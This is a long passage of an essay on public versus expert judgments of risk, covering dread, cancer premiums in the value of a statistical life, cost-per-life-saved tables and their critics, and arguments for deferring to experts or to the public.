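One finding from the 1979 study counts against this explanation. The experts described the hazards on the nine scales much as everyone else did, but their risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine. They could apparently describe nuclear power as dreaded and catastrophic without considering it very risky. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts rated whether "people" dread a hazard and may have been reporting the public's feelings instead of their own.

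Sunstein also suspects that "dread" is just another word for fear, so it can't explain why people are afraid. He adds that the word may partly mean that the risk is large, since people dread cancer but not attacks by unicorns. The scores from 2013 suggest that dread and perceived risk are different. People rated smoking as riskier than surgery or flying, but they dreaded it much less. Sunstein is still right that dread doesn't explain much. If people say they have a gut fear of nuclear power, we still need to find out what they are afraid of.

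Sunstein's most serious objection is that people may rank hazards oddly because they are wrong about how many people each one kills. In one of Slovic's studies of 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th. Sunstein can't see how consent or fairness would explain that gap, and thinks people believed smoking was much deadlier. He proposes checking whether people's estimates of deaths are accurate and whether those estimates correlate with their fears.

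Slovic's group had already asked people for such estimates. League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, yet they rated it the riskiest because they were thinking about disasters. When asked how many people would die in an especially bad year, almost 40 percent of respondents gave figures that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over 25 percent implied at least 100,000. A government study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it in any year. That figure left out later cancers, which respondents may reasonably have counted, but 100,000 deaths is about 30 times as many.

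Fear of nuclear power therefore seems to combine a value with a factual belief. People might mind a disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths, and they might overestimate how bad the disaster would be. Correcting their estimate could greatly reduce the fear without removing it. Slovic's evidence refutes the idea that people rank hazards only by how many deaths they expect in a normal year, but it doesn't show that their rankings would stay the same if they were better informed.

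Sunstein and Slovic disagree less than the phrase "rival rationality" suggests. Sunstein calls experts "genuinely obtuse" if they look only at the number of lives at stake, and he thinks it is reasonable to give more weight to dangers that are hard to avoid, involve special suffering or mainly threaten children. But he denies that this requires a different kind of rationality.

### Costs and benefits that people don't see

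Another explanation for these disagreements, from Howard Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997), is that experts and the public care about roughly the same things but notice different ones. Every precaution has drawbacks, and every risk people accept has some benefit. When people notice both the danger and the drawbacks of avoiding it, they weigh one against the other. When they notice only the danger, they think "better safe than sorry". When they notice only the drawbacks, they think "waste not, want not" and resent the precaution, as many drivers once resented seat belts.

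A cancer risk is especially easy to notice. Margolis points out that even a one-in-a-million chance of cancer makes people think of someone dying of it, and almost everyone has known someone who did. Very few people can picture as clearly what a government department gives up when it wastes a million dollars on an unnecessary cleanup. Experts are familiar with both sides of the choice because they have dealt with them for years.

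This account predicts that people will worry less about a risk once they learn the drawbacks of a precaution against it. Sunstein takes an example from Margolis, in which parents in New York City demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk to pupils was small. When the parents learned that the removal would close schools for weeks, many of them turned against it. The risk from the asbestos hadn't changed, and the children still hadn't consented to it, so Slovic's factors can't easily explain the parents' change of mind.

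Margolis also cites saccharin, an artificial sweetener that counted as a carcinogen under the usual US rules. The public pressed Congress to stop regulators from banning it. This example is less persuasive because people choose to put saccharin in their coffee, and Slovic's theory also predicts that people worry less about risks they choose.

The asbestos case doesn't show that the parents stopped caring about involuntary risks to their children. They may have minded the asbestos as much as ever but decided that removing it wasn't worth several weeks of missed school. The case would fully support Margolis only if the parents had also concluded that the asbestos was less dangerous than they had thought, and we can't tell from the story whether they did.

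The affect heuristic partly supports Margolis. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) confirmed that it leads people to judge a technology safer once they have read about its benefits. But those people aren't reasoning better. If an AI told the parent with the loaf of bread only how well preservatives prevent mould, the parent might worry less without having learned anything about the risks.

Margolis also objects that the psychometric research leaves the expected number of deaths off a list of 19 factors said to affect public concern. He finds it bizarre to suggest that likely harm hardly matters to people, and thinks they use many of the 19 factors to justify a fear they already have. Some combination of the factors can justify worrying about almost anything. His complaint about the omission is fair to the list but less fair to Slovic's group, who found that they could predict lay people's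 risk scores almost perfectly from two of the scales, dread and lethality, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

### Would people pay more to avoid a dreaded death?

Economists can test whether dread matters by holding the chance of death fixed. In a typical survey, they ask people how much they would pay to cut their risk of dying in a road accident by 2 in 100,000, and how much for the same cut in their risk of dying of cancer. If the answers are $200 and $300, the value of a statistical life is $10 million for road deaths and $15 million for cancer deaths, a cancer premium of 50 percent.

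A Swedish study, *Dread and Risk Elimination Premium for the Value of a Statistical Life* (2019), found much larger premiums. People valued preventing cancer deaths 92 to 113 percent more than preventing road deaths, and preventing deaths from ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, 118 percent more. But they also valued preventing deaths from sudden cardiac arrest 73 percent more, even though these deaths involve little prolonged suffering. The premium for cancer over cardiac arrest was only about 11 to 23 percent.

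Most of the Swedish cancer premium may therefore reflect how people view road accidents more than how they view cancer. Drivers may think they can avoid a crash by being careful, or may not believe their own risk is as high as the figure in the survey. The study also found a higher premium for cancers that kill sooner after diagnosis, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people were paying mainly to avoid a long illness.

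Other researchers have found smaller premiums or none. In 2014, Viscusi and colleagues reported a premium of about 21 percent for bladder cancer from arsenic in drinking water. *All cancers are not created equal* (2023) lists that study and two others that found a cancer premium, and three studies published between 2010 and 2020 that found no significant difference. The premium could plausibly be anywhere between zero and roughly 100 percent.

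Survey design may explain some of the disagreement. According to a report for ECHA, the European Union's chemicals agency, critics distrust these surveys because nobody has to pay and because details that shouldn't matter can affect the answers. People who are told that two risks are equal may not believe it. People also respond weakly to the size of small risks, so they may just name a higher price for whatever sounds worse. Delay makes comparison even harder, because a carcinogen may take decades to kill, and many people would pay less to prevent a death in 20 years than one next year.

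Alberini and Ščasný (2018), in *The benefits of avoiding cancer (or dying from cancer)*, used a more careful design. They surveyed people aged 45 to 60 in four European countries, separated the chance of getting cancer from the chance of dying of it, and described the pain and the effects on daily life. Surveys like this can show whether people are paying to avoid death, illness or the word "cancer", which a single premium can't show.

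If an agency counts cancer deaths double, it will favour a programme that prevents six of them over an equally expensive one that prevents ten road deaths. *Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (2016) records that Britain's Health and Safety Executive adopted this doubling in 2001, while planning research into whether it was justified. The European Commission recommended a factor of 1.5 in the same year. The case for both factors rested largely on the long illness that usually comes before a cancer death, and on the dread of dying that goes with it.

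American regulators have been more cautious. The EPA usually bases its value of a statistical life on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, where deaths are mostly sudden. In 2000 it asked the EEAC, a committee of outside economists, whether to adjust that value for cancer. All but one member saw too little theory and evidence for most of the proposed adjustments. They recommended keeping the ordinary value and testing how much the results changed under other assumptions. When the EPA regulated arsenic in drinking water soon afterwards, it included a test that raised the value by 7 percent because the exposure was involuntary and hard to control.

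About a decade later, EPA staff proposed a provisional premium for cancer while they did more research. The agency's Science Advisory Board agreed in 2011 that the public might value reducing cancer risk differently from reducing the risk of fatal injury. But *Estimated values of avoiding cancer risks by cancer site and population* reports that regulators still normally use the ordinary value for all deaths and economists still disagree about a premium.

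EPA now sometimes puts no dollar value on cancer. It recently proposed loosening controls on plants that sterilize goods with ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen. The agency calculated what the industry would save but declined to quantify the health benefits that people would lose (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), so a cancer premium would not have changed the calculation.

### Which parts of dread would survive the facts?

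Even with accurate figures for every hazard, people would still object to suffering. Months of pain before death are a real harm that a count of deaths leaves out. Respecting this part of dread requires only a fuller description of what the hazard does to people. But an agency should not count the suffering twice by adding a cancer premium to a separate estimate of the cost of illness.

People would also keep objecting to risks that others impose on them, even if they knew the facts. But Sunstein shows that the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is too crude to capture what people mind. He would ask whether the people at risk know about it and how difficult or expensive it would be for them to avoid. Many shoppers can buy food grown without pesticides, while many commuters have no practical way to get to work without a car. Margolis adds that nobody chooses to share the road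 with drunk drivers. Someone who learned these facts might still believe that consent matters, but worry less about pesticides and more about traffic.

A person can also know how small a dump's risk is and still object that it is unfair for a poor neighbourhood to bear all of it while a company elsewhere makes the profit. Accurate information could strengthen the objection if it showed that the neighbourhood had three other dumps. But Margolis points out that fairness can count against the objection too, because people usually think it selfish to demand that others bear large costs to avoid a trivial risk. If a state spends its budget on the dump and has nothing left for radon, families with radon in their basements can also complain of unfairness.

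The desire for control is partly a mistake. Many people feel safer when they are driving, even if they drive no better than anyone else. Control sometimes does make drivers safer, since they can slow down on ice, but an accurate estimate of their risk would already include that. Margolis notes that few people would be frightened to have a chauffeur, although they would be giving up control of the car. Some people may value control for its own sake, as part of running their own lives, and they could keep that value after learning that control doesn't make them safer.

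Aversion to catastrophe is harder to classify. The neighbour who knew the plant's odds and still wanted it closed had made no factual error, and a disaster can destroy a community in a way that scattered deaths do not. But few people may share this aversion once the total number of deaths is clear. In a 1995 study, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found that people valued safety on the London Underground about 50 percent more than safety on the roads. The premium came mainly from a lack of control and choice, and they found no clear sign that people would pay extra to avoid large accidents as such.

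Slovic also defends the public's reaction to disasters on the grounds that an accident can be a warning that a technology is more dangerous, or its managers less competent, than people had thought. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but people could reasonably learn something from it about how well companies ran their reactors. This kind of concern should respond to evidence. If later inspections showed that the plants were well run, someone worried only about management would have less reason to fear them.

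The same is true of fear of the unknown. It makes sense to be cautious about an untested chemical, but less so after decades of good data. Public attitudes can change this way. Nuclear power stood out as an unknown risk in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on that factor. Margolis gives the counterexample of nuclear waste shipments, which still seemed new and frightening after tens of thousands of trips without a notable accident. He also asks why a delay before the harm should make a risk worse, since hardly anyone would choose to get cancer tomorrow rather than in 20 years. Delay can make a hazard harder to detect, which is a good reason for caution, but few people would argue that delay is bad in itself.

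Some people would accept the figures, have no complaint about consent or fairness, and still feel dread. Margolis observes that people with a terror of spiders or flying often consider their own fear excessive and try to overcome it. A nervous flyer who pays for a course to cure the fear doesn't regard it as a value, even though accident statistics won't remove it.

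## What is the case for following experts?

Even where dread expresses a value, acting on it can cost lives, because money spent on a dreaded hazard is no longer available for a deadlier one. Technocrats build their case on this trade-off. In outline, it goes:

1. A society can spend only so much on reducing risks.
2. If it spends too much on small risks, people die of larger ones that the same money could have reduced.
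3. Experts are better than the public at estimating risks and the cost of reducing them.
4. Experts should therefore set the priorities.

John Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999), cites an EPA estimate that the United States would spend about $250 billion on pollution control in 2000, or 2.6 percent of its gross national product. He thinks tens of thousands of lives depend on whether officials allocate such money wisely.

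The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because experts could know exactly how many people each hazard kills and still not know whether a town should care more about its dump or its basements. The argument also assumes a goal, usually that the money should prevent as many deaths, or save as many years of life, as possible, and toxicologists have no special knowledge of whether that goal is right.

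### What Breyer and Sunstein propose

Stephen Breyer made the best-known version of the argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), a year before he joined the US Supreme Court. The circle is made up of public alarm, the strict laws Congress passes in response, and agencies' uncertain methods for estimating risk, each of which worsens the others. One of his examples is a waste dump in a New Hampshire swamp, from a case he had heard as a judge. No children played there, but after years of work the site was clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The government wanted a company to spend another $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days.

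Breyer proposed a small corps of civil servants who would gain experience in the health agencies, Congress and the White House budget office. They would compare risks across the whole government and move resources from small problems to large ones. Elected politicians could still overrule them.

Sunstein thinks the psychology of risk mostly supports this plan. If people treat safety as all or nothing and overreact to small signs of danger, he argues, regulators should put "large filters" between public opinion and their priorities. His book *Risk and Reason* (2002) relies more on a procedure than on a new body of experts. Agencies would estimate the costs and benefits of each rule, and would have to explain why they adopted any rule whose costs exceeded its benefits. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and would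 allow extra precautions against them.

Neither man wants experts to rule alone. In the 2001 essay, Sunstein objects that a purely technocratic system would treat all deaths alike, although some are especially bad, and would fail in practice if the public didn't trust it. He wants officials to respond to people's values but not their errors, which assumes that someone can tell the two apart.

### What it costs to save a life

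The main evidence that governments misdirect their spending comes from tables of cost per life saved. John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, compiled one of the first. Morrall's *A Review of the Record* (1986) covers 44 federal rules that agencies had adopted, proposed or rejected. These six come from a copy of his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*:

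| Rule | Yearly risk of death to those exposed | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer steering columns (1967) | 7.7 in 100,000 | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Gas heaters without a flue (1980) | 2.7 in 100,000 | 63 | $100,000 |
| Chlorination by-products in drinking water (1979) | 6 in 1 million | 322 | $300,000 |
| Benzene leaks (1984) | 2.1 in 100,000 | 0.31 | $2.8 million |
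| Arsenic in workplaces (1978) | 1.8 in 1,000 | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| Hazardous waste disposal on land (proposed 1986) | 2.3 in 100 million | 2.5 | $3.5 billion |

The median cost per life saved was $500,000 for rules against accidents and $37.6 million for rules against cancer. At those costs, Morrall calculated, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules. He attributed much of the difference to Congress, which usually required "reasonable" or "practicable" measures in safety laws but often required something close to absolute protection in health laws.

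Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) found the same pattern in a larger survey, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, which gathered published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Morrall's are mostly predictions that agencies made at the time of each decision, and he changed some of them. In 12 cases he replaced an agency's risk estimate with one from a published study, and he often cut the claimed effectiveness of safety rules from 100 percent to about 50 percent. He also counted nonfatal injuries as fractions of a death, with 50 avoided hospital stays equal to one life saved.

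### Two hazards compared

Hazardous waste ranked first in Roper's list of public concerns, and indoor air pollution tenth. A cost-benefit analyst could compare them using two rules from Morrall's table. One, which EPA proposed in 1986, would restrict the disposal of hazardous waste on land. The other, which another agency introduced in 1980, required a safety shut-off on gas heaters without a flue, which can fill a room with carbon monoxide.

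The analyst first needs a value for preventing a death. Morrall counted 16 careful studies of what people will pay to reduce their own risks, with an average of $3.3 million per life. Dividing this by the cost of saving a life gives the benefit from each dollar spent:

$$\text{heaters: } \frac{\$3.3 \text{ million}}{\$100{,}000} = 33 \qquad\qquad \text{waste: } \frac{\$3.3 \text{ million}}{\$3.5 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.001$$

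Each dollar spent on the heater rule produces $33 of benefit, while each dollar spent on the waste rule produces a tenth of a cent. The analyst would approve the heater rule and reject the waste rule, reversing the public's ranking.

Dread of hazardous waste could hardly change this result. To justify the waste rule, people would have to mind a death from hazardous waste about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary death. In surveys about cancer, even the highest premiums only slightly more than double the value of preventing a death. If the figures are right, someone who still wanted the waste rule would need a reason other than the deaths it prevents.

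In closer cases, the result can depend on whether dread is given extra weight. The benzene rule cost $2.8 million per life saved. Its costs exceed its benefits if a life is worth $1.7 million, the median of Morrall's 16 studies, but not if cancer deaths count double, as Britain's safety regulator once assumed. Learning more about benzene wouldn't help the analyst decide whether to double the value.

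The result for waste also depends on how much the analyst discounts future costs and benefits. Morrall discounted them by 10 percent for each year of delay, so a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about a seventeenth of a death prevented today. Buried waste can take decades to leak, and cancer takes decades more to develop. If the deaths were on average 73 years away, discounting alone would explain the gap between $3.3 million and $3.5 billion.

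### Would better priorities save 60,000 lives?

In 1996 Tengs and her supervisor at Harvard, John Graham, estimated what the United States was losing through poor priorities, using 185 life-saving measures for which they had national figures. According to Tengs's summary the following year for NCPA, a think tank, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years. The difference came to roughly 60,000 lives a year, and Graham called the failure to save them "statistical murder".

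Tengs gave an example of how to save some of those lives. Industry was spending $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which saved at most one life a decade. A fifth of black newborns were not being screened for sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would give those children a total of 192 more years of life. Controlling the emissions cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, so people living near the plants would lose a total of about three days.

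Sunstein cites this research when he writes that better priorities could save tens of thousands of lives. Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, argues that the research can't support such a claim. Heinzerling, a law professor, had testified against Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations, so she was hardly neutral, but several of her criticisms concern documented facts.

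Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and EPA had never implemented 79 of those. Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unimplemented. They must therefore have assumed that at least 59 of the 79 were at least partly in effect, although no agency required them. Tengs replied that, according to the experts she and Graham consulted, some companies might have adopted the measures anyway. Heinzerling finds it implausible that companies would volunteer for controls this expensive. If they didn't, the study's estimate of lives saved includes lives saved by redirecting money that nobody was spending.

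The list also contained duplicates. Controls on arsenic from glass plants appeared twice, and controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times, because several analysts had studied them. The most expensive item in the 1995 survey, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that EPA had never proposed. Officials had already rejected many of the least cost-effective rules in these tables. In Morrall's data, the median cost per life saved was $2 million for the rules agencies adopted and $289 million for those they rejected.

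Even if the total of 60,000 lives a year were right, an environment department could achieve little of it. Heinzerling reports that more than half of the potential gain came from medicine, and less than 2 percent, or at most about 1,200 lives a year, from moving money between EPA's own programmes. Tengs counted private and public spending together, but when an official excuses a phosphorus company from buying filters, the company keeps the money and the official can't spend it on newborns.

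Tengs told the Senate that the two papers were not about the output of the regulatory system and that people who used them to attack EPA misrepresented them. However, in her summary for NCPA, she repeated the analysis for 139 government regulations alone and found that the same $4.1 billion could save 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000.

Morrall also defended his work in *Saving Lives* (2003), which extended his table to 76 rules and argued that most of the specific criticisms rested on mistakes and misrepresentations. He again found that rules against accidents and heart disease saved lives more cheaply than rules against cancer. The evidence is fairly good that some precautions save far more lives per dollar than others. The evidence for the figure of 60,000 is much weaker, too weak to use it as an estimate of what regulators could achieve by ignoring public fears.

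### Are experts better judges of risk?

Toxicologists know more than the public about how a dose of a chemical affects the body, and epidemiologists know how many people die of strokes. It is less clear that experts judge risk better in general. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies that compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or more accurately.

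Few of the studies checked anyone's answers against a known outcome. The best-known one, *Rating the Risks*, had only 15 experts, including a geographer and a lawyer, and they could not have been specialists in most of the 30 hazards. Experts also tend to differ from the public in ways unrelated to their training. Sunstein reports Slovic's finding that men fear almost every risk less than women do, as do people with more education and income compared with those who have less. So a panel of well-paid men might rate pesticides as safer than the public does even if they knew nothing about pesticides.

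Rowe and Wright's review is a good reason to distrust experts' casual impressions, but it is less informative about their judgments when they consult death records, run trials or measure the radon in a house. Breyer's panel, for example, would not have needed to guess how many Americans die of diabetes. The technocratic premise is strongest when experts can rely on data and methods, and weaker when they have to go beyond them.

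Slovic's group had warned of this in 1979. They described an exercise in which seven prominent engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the right answer, but none of the ranges contained it. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that doctors were no less susceptible than patients to the way lung cancer statistics were presented. Doctors choosing between treatments were less attracted to surgery when they read how many patients died than when they read the equivalent figures for how many survived.

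Experts' judgments can also reflect their interests and their colleagues' views. Toxicologists who work for industry are more optimistic about risks than other toxicologists, which Slovic called an "affiliation bias". In Britain, female toxicologists rated risks as more serious than their male colleagues did. Sunstein adds that experts are vulnerable to cascades, and suggests that some doctors diagnosed Lyme disease because they had heard other doctors connect it with certain symptoms. He thinks discussion among like-minded colleagues probably explains much of the affiliation bias, since such groups tend to become more extreme in the direction they already lean.

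Experts can agree and still have the wrong priorities. Before 1986, leading economists who studied workplace regulation recommended that the government shift its attention from accidents to disease. They reasoned that workers and employers could see the danger of an unguarded machine but not of a carcinogen. Morrall's figures instead supported focusing on accidents.

Experts can also disagree so widely that an official who defers to them still has to choose which one to follow. Tengs and colleagues reported two estimates of the cost per year of life saved by controlling arsenic from glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million. Their two estimates for banning a type of foam insulation were $11,000 and $220,000.

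Cancer risks are hard to estimate partly because the data often come from animals, or from workers exposed to much higher doses than the public. Morrall thinks agencies exaggerate the risks by choosing cautious assumptions at each step. Heinzerling thinks they may understate them, because most of the human studies followed fairly healthy white men, while children and the elderly may be more vulnerable. Both could be right about different chemicals. When the data are inconclusive, a regulator has to decide whether it is worse to ban a harmless substance or permit a dangerous one, and scientific training doesn't resolve that question.

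### How technocrats reply

Technocrats can accept most of this and point out that the alternative is public opinion, which has many of the same biases and is less informed. Sunstein concedes that experts are likely to be biased when they work for someone with a stake in the answer. The sensible response is to ask who paid for a study and to get a second one. An expert analysis also shows its assumptions, so critics can find its mistakes in a way they can't with a poll result. Because the 1996 study's sources were public, for example, Heinzerling could show that it included rules nobody had adopted.

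They also deny that cost-benefit analysis is a way to avoid regulating. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008), Graham draws on his years in the White House from 2001 to 2006 to argue that, in an administration friendly to business, analysis often protected rules by showing that they were worth their cost. His examples include rules on diesel exhaust and pollution from coal plants. His office also began sending agencies letters that urged them to consider new rules. He is defending his own record, but the argument makes sense, because a regulator who can show that a rule saves many lives cheaply can answer an industry that opposes it.

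Graham agrees that analysts should do more to weigh benefits they can't quantify and to ensure that the poor are treated fairly. Better tables would therefore partly answer Heinzerling's complaint that the tables ignore nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems. An analyst can count prevented asthma attacks and fish deaths among a rule's benefits, but someone still has to decide how many asthma attacks are as bad as one death.

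Discounting is harder to fix this way because critics object to the principle itself. Morrall argues that anyone who discounts costs has to discount lives too. Otherwise, a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years would look better than an equally expensive rule that saves 99 now. Tengs adds that without discounting, a government would always do better to invest its money and save more lives later, so it would never save anyone.

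Heinzerling replies that no real government would reason like this, and that a town can't postpone a cleanup for decades and still prevent the same cancers. She also points out that at the 5 percent discount rate Tengs and Graham used, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. This shows that a constant rate gives absurd results over centuries, but it doesn't refute Morrall's point about ten years. A regulator still needs some way to compare lives saved at different times.

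### Where deference on facts ends

A value judgment can easily look like a technical detail, as the choice of discount rate shows. Morrall used 10 percent a year, and Tengs and Graham used 5. For a death 30 years away, this difference alone changes the cost of saving a life by a factor of four, even if they agree on every fact about the chemical. Economists can say what interest money earns, but that doesn't settle how much today's taxpayers owe to people who will get cancer in 2056.

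The same is true of the choice between counting lives and counting years of life. Counting years favours measures that save children, such as sickle cell screening, over those that prevent cancers in old age. Tengs thinks this is right because everyone dies eventually, so policy can only prevent deaths that come too early. Heinzerling thinks it treats older people as less worth protecting. Neither has made a factual mistake, and a public that sided with Heinzerling would not be showing ignorance of risk.

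An AI that ranks hazards for a state environment department should therefore defer to good evidence on how many people each hazard harms, how sure scientists are, and what a remedy would cost. It should keep to those estimates even if 40,000 commenters are frightened. But it has no comparable reason to adopt the analysts' discount rate, or their choice to count lives or years of life. It could run the ranking under several rates and weights and show officials which hazards change rank. Faulty gas heaters would stay near the top under almost any rate or weight, since a cheap device prevents deaths immediately. The rank of benzene leaks would depend on how much people value avoiding cancer.

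## What is the case for following the public?

Populists can admit that toxicologists know more about benzene than voters do and still object to letting experts set priorities. They have four independent arguments: citizens have a right to govern the risks they bear, lay people know things that experts miss, policies fail when the public doesn't trust the people behind them, and judgments about risk express values on which nobody is an expert.

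### The right to decide

A surgeon usually knows far better than her patient what an operation will do, but she still needs his consent. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that people who live near a chemical plant have a similar right to consent. Knowing exactly how large a risk is doesn't give an engineer the authority to impose it on them.

She also thinks that when the evidence is unclear, regulators should try harder to avoid permitting a dangerous chemical than to avoid banning a harmless one, because the neighbours get less of the profit than the makers, know less about the chemical and have fewer ways to protect themselves. But this reasoning depends on the assumption that a needless ban mainly hurts the makers, and often it doesn't. Hospitals, for instance, depend on ethylene oxide to sterilize equipment, even though it can cause cancer.

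The comparison with surgery is also limited, because a patient who refuses an operation decides only for himself. A town can't close a plant for the residents who fear it and keep it open for those who work there, so in practice consent becomes a majority vote, and the people who lose haven't consented. Voters' mistakes also harm others, such as families with radon in their basements. The right to decide is therefore a right to a fair say, which gives officials a good reason to carry out a lawful vote even if they think it is mistaken.

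### Biden's challenge to Breyer

In July 1994, a year after publishing his plan for a corps of risk experts, Stephen Breyer testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee as a Supreme Court nominee. He brought up women who go without mammograms because they can't afford them or find a place that offers them. Joseph Biden, the committee's chairman, called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that Americans would change their cultural values if they saw the costs and benefits, according to an editorial in the Roanoke Times. A Harvard law student journal reviewed Breyer's book under the book's own title, *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1994), and the reviewer remarked that one might think Breyer had proposed abolishing democracy.

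Biden's main example was care for the old, which he discussed in an exchange printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nomination of Stephen G. Breyer to be an Associate Justice* (1995). He said that a quarter of all American health spending went on the last three months of people's lives, and that the same money might do more good if spent on immunizing children. But he said Americans had consciously chosen to do the "economically imprudent thing", and he wanted to know whether judges would respect that choice.

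Breyer agreed with him. "There is no economics that tells you the right result", he replied, adding that people should make such decisions through their elected representatives. But he was talking about judges, who in his view lack both the information and the contact with the public to make these choices. In his book he had proposed giving civil servants more influence, and in his reply he didn't say how much they should have.

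Biden was right that a country can know the price of something and buy it anyway. But people can also change their minds without changing their values once they see what they would have to give up, as the New York parents did over asbestos. Biden's figure for end-of-life spending was also probably wrong. In a 1996 review, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel put end-of-life care at 10 to 12 percent of American health spending. If the committee's chairman was off by a factor of two, it is hard to believe that the public had knowingly approved the spending.

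### What the sheep farmers knew

The best-known case of experts missing something comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the high pastures there. Ministers first assured the public there was nothing to worry about. In June they banned farmers in the area from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and told them to expect the ban to last about three weeks.

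Government scientists had assumed that the caesium would bind to the soil and the grass would soon be clean. Caesium does bind to lowland clay soils, but in acid upland peat it stays available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, described the episode in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on the ground to bind the caesium and fenced sheep into plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs in the valleys until the radiation fell, unaware that grass was scarce there and that the farms badly needed it for later. Many farmers suspected that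 some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists eventually attributed about half of the caesium to sources older than Chernobyl, including that fire and weapons tests.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a general explanation for cases like this in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). A policy affects people differently depending on where they live and what they do, so knowledge of its effects is scattered among them. In one of her examples, many of the village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal excluded women, who gathered most of the firewood and so knew a good deal about what the forest could supply. She thinks votes, petitions and protests are valuable partly because officials can learn from them that a policy isn't working.

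It is less clear that this supports following the public at large. The farmers knew about sheep and grazing, but other scientists worked out how caesium behaves in peat. Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers' decades of relevant experience made them experts without certificates. Londoners who were nervous about lamb had no such experience. Local knowledge of this kind is also knowledge of facts, so a technocrat should want it as much as a populist does. An AI reading 40,000 public comments should notice the one from a resident who has watched the creek behind the school flood every spring, and it could do that without counting how many commenters agree.

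### Trust

Slovic makes a more practical argument. People can block even a good policy if they don't trust those who run it, and trust is much easier to lose than to gain. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 students how 45 pieces of news about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only item that raised trust substantially was news of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

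Slovic was thinking of the American search for a nuclear waste site. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate, although the state objected and did not trust the federal government's assurances. The government spent billions of dollars on the site and never opened it.

News doesn't affect everyone's trust in the same way, though. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) tried a similar exercise with 396 people in Britain, using news about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people who already had firm opinions mostly interpreted the news as supporting them. Only people in the middle clearly gave more weight to bad news. So an agency that behaves well may never win over its opponents.

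The need for trust also supports honesty more than obedience. In the early 1990s, the British government repeatedly told people that beef was safe despite an epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, in cattle. In 1996 it announced that the disease had probably infected humans. An official inquiry later concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. Ministers could have avoided it by admitting how little anyone knew, whatever policy they then chose. A government that adopts a precaution it privately considers useless, just to look responsive, risks its credibility in the same way.

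### Risk judgments as expressions of value

Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that economists misread workers when they value safety by the extra pay in dangerous jobs. A miner who takes a risky job to feed his children is acting on a duty to them, and he hasn't agreed that his life is worth little. As a citizen, he can consistently vote for stricter mine safety than he would pay for as a consumer. If she is right, the gap between what people buy and what they vote for doesn't prove that they have miscalculated.

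The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Risk and Culture* (1982), arguing that people choose which dangers to fear in ways that defend the kind of society they want. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, worked with Slovic and others to develop this into a psychological theory of cultural cognition, the tendency to form factual beliefs about risks that fit one's view of how society should be ordered.

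The theory places people on two scales. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale measures whether they think wealth, authority and social roles should depend on rank or be shared more equally. The individualism-communitarianism scale measures whether they think people should mostly look after themselves or put collective needs first. A small-business owner who respects tradition and resents regulators would probably be a hierarchical individualist, while a union organizer who wants higher taxes on the rich would be an egalitarian communitarian. The business owner has a motive to doubt that factories are poisoning anyone, because if they were, the government would have to step in. The organizer already sees industry as a source of inequality and readily believes that it is dangerous as well.

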